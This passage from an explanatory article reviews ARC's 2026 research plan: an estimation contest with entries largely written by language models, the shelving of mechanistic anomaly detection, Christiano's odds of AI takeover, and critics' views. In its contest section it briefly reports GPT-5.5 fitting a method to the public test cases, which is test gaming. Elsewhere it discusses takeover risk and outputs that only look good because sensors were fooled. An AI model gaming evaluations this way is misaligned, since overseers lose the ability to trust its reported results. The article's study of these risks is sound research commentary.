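AIcrowd said it chose the Phase 2 networks to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. The ratio of depth to width fell from 1/8 to 1/64, the same as in the four-layer networks of width 256 that ARC used in its paper. If the squared error grows like $(L/n)^K$, as Wu and colleagues conjecture, this change should reduce it by a factor of 64 for $K=2$ and 512 for $K=3$.

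The new shape also made the fixed directions harder to use. In 1,024 dimensions the complete set has 1,050,624 directions, about 16 times as many as the budget covers. Smaller sets are possible but inefficient. In skye_nygaard's Phase 1 tests, using a quarter of the directions gave six times the error.

An early Phase 2 entry suggests that the change had the intended effect on simple methods. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) compares ordinary covariance propagation with an improved form of random sampling on 100 public networks. Covariance propagation scored $4.1\times10^{-7}$ and used 2.4% of the budget, while sampling scored $10.7\times10^{-7}$. The sampler ran only 4,038 inputs, but even with a full tenth of the budget it would have scored about $6.6\times10^{-7}$, still worse than covariance propagation.

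The submitted program combined the two, weighting covariance propagation 75% and sampling 25%, and scored $3.0\times10^{-7}$. The combination helped because the two methods' errors were almost uncorrelated. This comparison does not show which methods led Phase 2, because it excludes the strongest samplers from Phase 1.

Phase 2 is closer to the conditions where ARC already knew its methods worked. A mechanistic winner there would show that people can improve those methods, but it would be little evidence of whether they can overcome the problem of depth. AIcrowd, however, expected 16 layers to be enough to keep depth a challenge.

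Phase 2 submissions closed on October 17. A participant wrote in a forum post that winners would be announced on November 15, but by early December 2026 neither AIcrowd nor ARC appeared to have published final results for either phase.

### Work by language models

ARC encouraged entrants to use language models and described the contest as partly an experiment in how far the models could get on a problem with a clear score. Many entrants relied on them heavily. The entrant skye_nygaard used several models for ideas, code, attempted proofs and the write-up, and warned that the explanation of the method was an interpretation of code that they "did not write line by line". Language models entirely drove the development of the Phase 2 entry that combined two methods. One Phase 1 participant listed Claude Opus 5 as a co-author, and another reported using billions of tokens without editing a line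 of code by hand.

The models also made mistakes that would not show up in a score. In one project, GPT-5.5 fitted a method to the public test cases, and a second model caught it. In another, a team designed a learned estimator around a component that used 61% of its compute, then found that deleting it changed the predictions only in the fifth significant figure.

At least four teams built the complete set of 66,048 directions. This is weaker evidence that the idea is a natural one than it would normally be if, as the participant andrei_bulzan suggested may have happened, entrants reached similar designs because they were asking similar models. ARC did not know in advance whether it could draw general lessons from entries written mostly by language models. The detailed write-ups make it more likely that it can, because they include failed attempts and measurements of where each method's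 error comes from.

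## 2026: How ARC and its critics value partial results

ARC's plan changed a good deal after Hilton mapped it in 2024. In June 2026, ARC published Winer's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which lists five ingredients the plan needs. Winer was not speaking for the whole organization, but this is the fullest public account of the plan since Hilton's.

| Ingredient | What it would do | Status in June 2026 |
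|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic estimators | Estimate a network's behavior from its weights | Working algorithms for several kinds of random problem |
| Structure and advice | Notice structure as training creates it, and turn it into advice for the estimator | No nontrivial example that ARC fully understands |
| Real data | Handle inputs that developers know only through examples | Very little work so far |
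| Something to align to | Give a score for how good an output or a state of the world is | Very little recent work |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection (optional) | Tell whether an output looks good for the right reasons | Mostly on hold |

Only the estimators have produced theorems and working code. Winer thinks this work is easy to divide among academics. For example, one researcher could extend the method for multilayer perceptrons to transformers while another studies a problem from condensed matter physics.

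ARC's best guess for structure involves a quantity called sophistication. The shortest program that prints a particular sequence of a million coin flips is about a million bits long, but "a million random bits" conveys everything important about the sequence. Sophistication measures the length of that important part, which describes a set in which the sequence looks typical. If advice could describe a trained network's weights this way, an estimator could treat them as a typical draw from an unusual distribution.

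According to Winer, within a few months the work on real data went from a problem ARC didn't know how to approach to a series of bounded technical questions that nobody had gotten around to.

Winer thinks the most neglected part of the plan is choosing what to align an AI to. Current proposals mix deferring to what the user later decides with deferring to the AI's own best guess about what an idealized version of the user would want. In either case, the AI must make the world better as the user will eventually judge it, without manipulating that judgment. Winer suspects that ARC's tools, if they work at all, could train an AI to do either, but doesn't expect anyone to be able to test this for years.

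### The first practical target becomes optional

In 2022 ARC recommended anomaly detection to experimenters as a nearer goal than ELK. By 2026 anomaly detection was the only ingredient Winer marked as optional, and Winer could not say how it would work. By then ARC had proved a theorem about beating random sampling, which it had adopted as a goal only in 2025.

ARC could continue without MAD because its estimation work never depended on it. Cumulant propagation dates from the 2022 paper on heuristic arguments, and the 2026 algorithm works without distinguishing normal reasons from abnormal ones. On the 2024 map, either LPE or MAD could have been enough to keep a model aligned on new inputs. Under the invented probabilities used earlier to illustrate that map, giving up MAD lowers the plan's chance of success from 8.8% to 6%.

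But ARC also wanted MAD as its main approach to ELK and as a way to improve imperfect catastrophe detectors. Winer notes that MAD might also help in choosing what to align an AI to, because a good standard has to distinguish a good world from one that only looks good because someone has hacked the cameras. ARC can therefore do without MAD only if someone can supply a standard that a capable AI cannot fool, and ARC has hardly worked on one.

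Nobody made mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) precise enough to test, so ARC set it aside without learning whether it could work. That decision is not evidence that MAD is impossible. Work on estimating average outputs advanced faster, partly because researchers can measure the error of an estimate. That is a good reason to study average outputs first, but it doesn't make them more relevant to the problem of deception.

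ARC has not dropped MAD entirely. MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, a page about the projects ARC supervises in a mentoring program for new AI safety researchers, lists it as a "philosophical" topic. Christiano has described an order of work in which ARC starts with exactly defined quantities, moves on to observable events that are still easy to define, and ends with hidden facts, such as whether the diamond is really in the vault. In 2022, MAD was meant to make that last problem practical. Christiano has some ideas about how to define hidden facts through the patterns they cause in what people observe, but he says these ideas are far from complete.

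### What Christiano's odds imply

When Christiano returned as executive director in 2026, he defended ARC's plan as a backup. He guessed there was a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods would break down before AI became broadly superhuman. By "break down" he meant that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. Other safety research might then provide months or years of extra time, but he expected people to spend much of it on emergencies. He therefore thought some of the difficult conceptual work should happen in advance.

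He estimates that ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals. To do so, ARC would have to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, including models trained on real-world data, and use those explanations to answer questions it could not answer by sampling. It would have to do all this before superhuman AI makes the researchers' labor obsolete.

The figure is close to earlier ones, even though ARC has since set aside its first practical target and proved its first theorem about beating sampling on deep networks. Xu gave the plan a one in seven chance in 2023, and Matolcsi recalled that people at ARC usually said 10–20%. These guesses refer to different deadlines and different versions of the plan, so they don't form a trend.

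Christiano estimated that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. The estimate includes what he called "smaller paths to impact", which he did not list.

He also did not publish the numbers behind his estimate. If ARC's work were responsible for the entire 10% chance of success, and success removed all danger, the risk would fall to 18%. His estimate is much more modest, and several sets of assumptions would produce it, including the invented ones below.

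| Added chance of success from ARC's work | Risk of takeover after success | Reduction from smaller paths | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0% | None | 18% |
| 10 points | 16% | None | 19.6% |
| 4 points | 10% | None | 19.6% |
| 2 points | 10% | 0.2 points | 19.6% |

Christiano's figures are consistent with the smaller paths accounting for half of the benefit or almost none of it, so they aren't enough to determine what an intermediate result is worth. If the share is half, ARC's partial results are valuable even if the plan fails, but if it is almost none, nearly all of the benefit depends on complete success.

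The starting figure of 20% was only an example, and it may be too low for the situation Christiano described later that year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarized Christiano's message as a 50% chance of disaster if developers move as fast as they can. The same proportional cut would lower that risk to 49%, but the cut would probably be smaller because developers moving that fast would leave ARC less time.

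Christiano also saw a significant chance that, if the bet fails, ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. If half of all failures became clear within a year, then out of 100 cases like ARC's, 10 would eventually succeed, 45 would have visibly failed by the end of the year, and 45 would turn out to be failures later. A year without a visible failure would therefore raise ARC's chance of success from 10% to about 18%.

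A year may also be too long. Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that the chance of superintelligence within a year was about one in three if developers did not slow down. If it came that soon, ARC might learn that its approach had failed too late for anyone to try another. Christiano also argued that AI companies should pause further algorithmic progress until they can secure their models and research secrets. Such a pause would give ARC more time as well.

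### Three views of partial success

The ARC researcher who replied to Matolcsi in 2025, apparently Hilton, justified the research by its goal of a framework for heuristic arguments that people could convincingly apply to neural networks. LPE and MAD would then serve as proofs of concept, and ARC could replace either with a better application. The hope that something useful would turn up along the way was part of the motivation, but the researcher did not rest the case on that hope or on the full plan.

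The argument is that such a framework would probably be useful for something, just as a complete reverse-engineering of a network would be. This is plausible, but the argument doesn't include a specific use. The researcher later conceded that a framework covering only exact tasks would not be enough for alignment. It might still let someone predict how often a chess program wins without playing the games.

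Matolcsi expected less, but thought it would be "pretty cool" if ARC's work produced a neat empirical technique, which might happen even if the plan is hopeless. Efforts to reverse-engineer networks had produced sparse autoencoders in this way. Sparse autoencoders also show the limits of such a success, because although they became a common tool, they did almost exactly as well as a simple measure of distance in EleutherAI's anomaly tests.

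If the main benefit is a useful technique, researchers might do better to look for one directly. Matolcsi considered it suboptimal to pursue a plan that is very unlikely to work for the sake of a possible by-product, and was more enthusiastic about simple experiments on an AI's plans. But Matolcsi did not think ARC should be judged more harshly for having an ambitious plan. Most interpretability researchers have no specific account of how their work will solve alignment, and ARC's results should have to meet the same standard as theirs.

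Replying to Matolcsi in 2026, Christiano called ARC's new answers bolder and "more falsifiable", which he thought would help ARC succeed or fail faster. For example, if ARC fails to explain a network that plays chess, it can no longer attribute the failure to an unexplained fact about the world.

He also said that explaining the tiny AlgZoo networks would be a huge milestone, and that ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training does. These signs of progress or failure are much clearer than any ARC could give for MAD. But ARC has not committed to a date by which it must explain a particular network, and "mechanistic" still has no formal definition, so ARC will have to judge for itself when the bet has failed.

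The three views would lead to different verdicts on the same result. If ARC proved that finding explanations takes far more computation than training, even for small networks, Christiano could count this as useful because the researchers could move to other projects. It would be a serious setback for the framework Hilton apparently had in mind, because applying that framework would take too much computation to be practical. Matolcsi would presumably ask whether ARC had produced any usable tools along the way. If ARC instead explained several AlgZoo networks with one method, all three would have reason to be pleased.

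### Assessments from outside ARC

No funder appears to have published an evaluation of ARC's work since it adopted the matching sampling principle. *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in an outside survey of alignment research, describes the new goal and estimates that between one and ten people work on it full time, but does not rate the work. ARC's website lists five full-time researchers. According to the survey, success should make alignment methods "human-legible", whereas ARC expects its explanations to be far too large for anyone to read.

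A visitor with a background in statistical physics was more positive. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center (2025)* says ELK made sense as philosophy but was hard to turn into experiments on real models. After two weeks at ARC in late 2025, the visitor praised the new agenda for explaining clearly how it could help align even superintelligent AI and for offering toy problems that people can solve. The daily work was mostly arguing about combinatorics at a whiteboard, which supports Winer's view that academics can contribute without first mastering the whole plan. But Winer had invited the visitor, who was working on ARC's problems, so the account isn't an independent evaluation. The toy problems also concerned estimation, the most advanced part of the plan.

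Researchers with a similar ambition have become less hopeful. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, told interviewer Robert Wiblin in 2025 that the most ambitious version of interpretability was probably dead. He saw no way to understand AIs' thinking deeply and reliably before competition pushes companies to deploy very powerful ones, and came to regard interpretability as one useful tool among many. Christiano considers ARC's approach quite similar to ambitious interpretability but more likely to work. He has also said that both are extremely hard and that he understands why other researchers prefer something more pragmatic.

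Some of the disagreement about ARC is about how well other alignment methods will work. Christiano thinks one of the main arguments against joining ARC is that existing methods may be good enough in principle but fail because developers apply them badly, in which case working on those methods would be better. One critic of his announcement doubted that any technique now in use could scale to much more capable systems, and said that most of what people call alignment work is adjusting the tasks used in training. If that critic is right, a backup plan matters more than Christiano's figures imply, even if its chance of success is the same.

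Another reader objected that no analysis of a model's computation can reveal which differences matter for alignment, because alignment also depends on what people want and on the situation. The same action can be helpful in one setting and negligent in another. A better estimator would not answer this objection, which applies to the plan's lack of a standard for good behavior. The objection matters less for narrower, exactly defined questions, such as whether a system read a file it had no permission to open.

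A partial success could also do harm. One reader suggested that if researchers found greatly compressed explanations of how an AI does something, they could probably build more efficient AIs. ARC expects an explanation to be about as large as the network it describes, which reduces this concern, but knowing a network's structure could still help someone improve it.

### Problems that AI can work on

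ARC wants AI to do some of its research. By April 2025 it was inviting expressions of interest from automation engineers, and in 2026 it advertised for someone to lead its automation work. By then, AI systems had become very good at solving well-posed mathematical problems.

This raises the value of stating a problem precisely. ARC can ask an AI system for an algorithm that estimates the permanents of random matrices of zeros and ones as efficiently as sampling, along with a proof that its error is small enough. A computer can check such a proof. ARC can't do the same with MAD because there is no statement to prove.

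Christiano's argument for preparing early depends partly on this difference. He expects AI to speed up most work during a crisis, but he worries that AI's strategic and conceptual research may remain "slop", optimized to look good in the short term. People would then have too little attention for ambitious projects that nobody had already organized. A list of well-posed problems would let ARC use a sudden increase in AI labor more quickly.

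The same reasoning lowers the value of solving each problem by hand. If an AI system will be able to find an algorithm for a few dollars next year, a researcher who spends six months on it now mainly gains time and understanding. The understanding may matter more, since Winer says ARC still learns new and important lessons from every architecture it studies. A correct algorithm that nobody understands might not teach those lessons. For example, the method behind the highest-ranked public entry in Phase 1 of ARC's contest remains unexplained.

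Precise statements also make it easier to question an AI system's results. One reader of Christiano's announcement reported calculating the accuracy of AlgZoo's 432-parameter network from its weights, which ARC has not managed to do efficiently. A summary by the AI model Fable gives the answer as 0.953019 and reports that random sampling gave exactly the same figure. But a measurement on a million random lists would typically differ from even a perfect calculation by about 0.0002. Exact agreement would be expected if the tool had sorted the errors from the same lists into categories and added them up again. The code is private, so others can't check. Running the method on noisy copies of the network, as ARC proposed, would help show whether it predicts accuracy.

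Other parts of the plan are harder to hand over to AI systems or to people. Winer says the questions about real data still require too much background to give to outside academics, though some could probably be separated with more work. Choosing something to align to requires a strong understanding of how ARC's methods would work and decent general knowledge of alignment, and few people have both.
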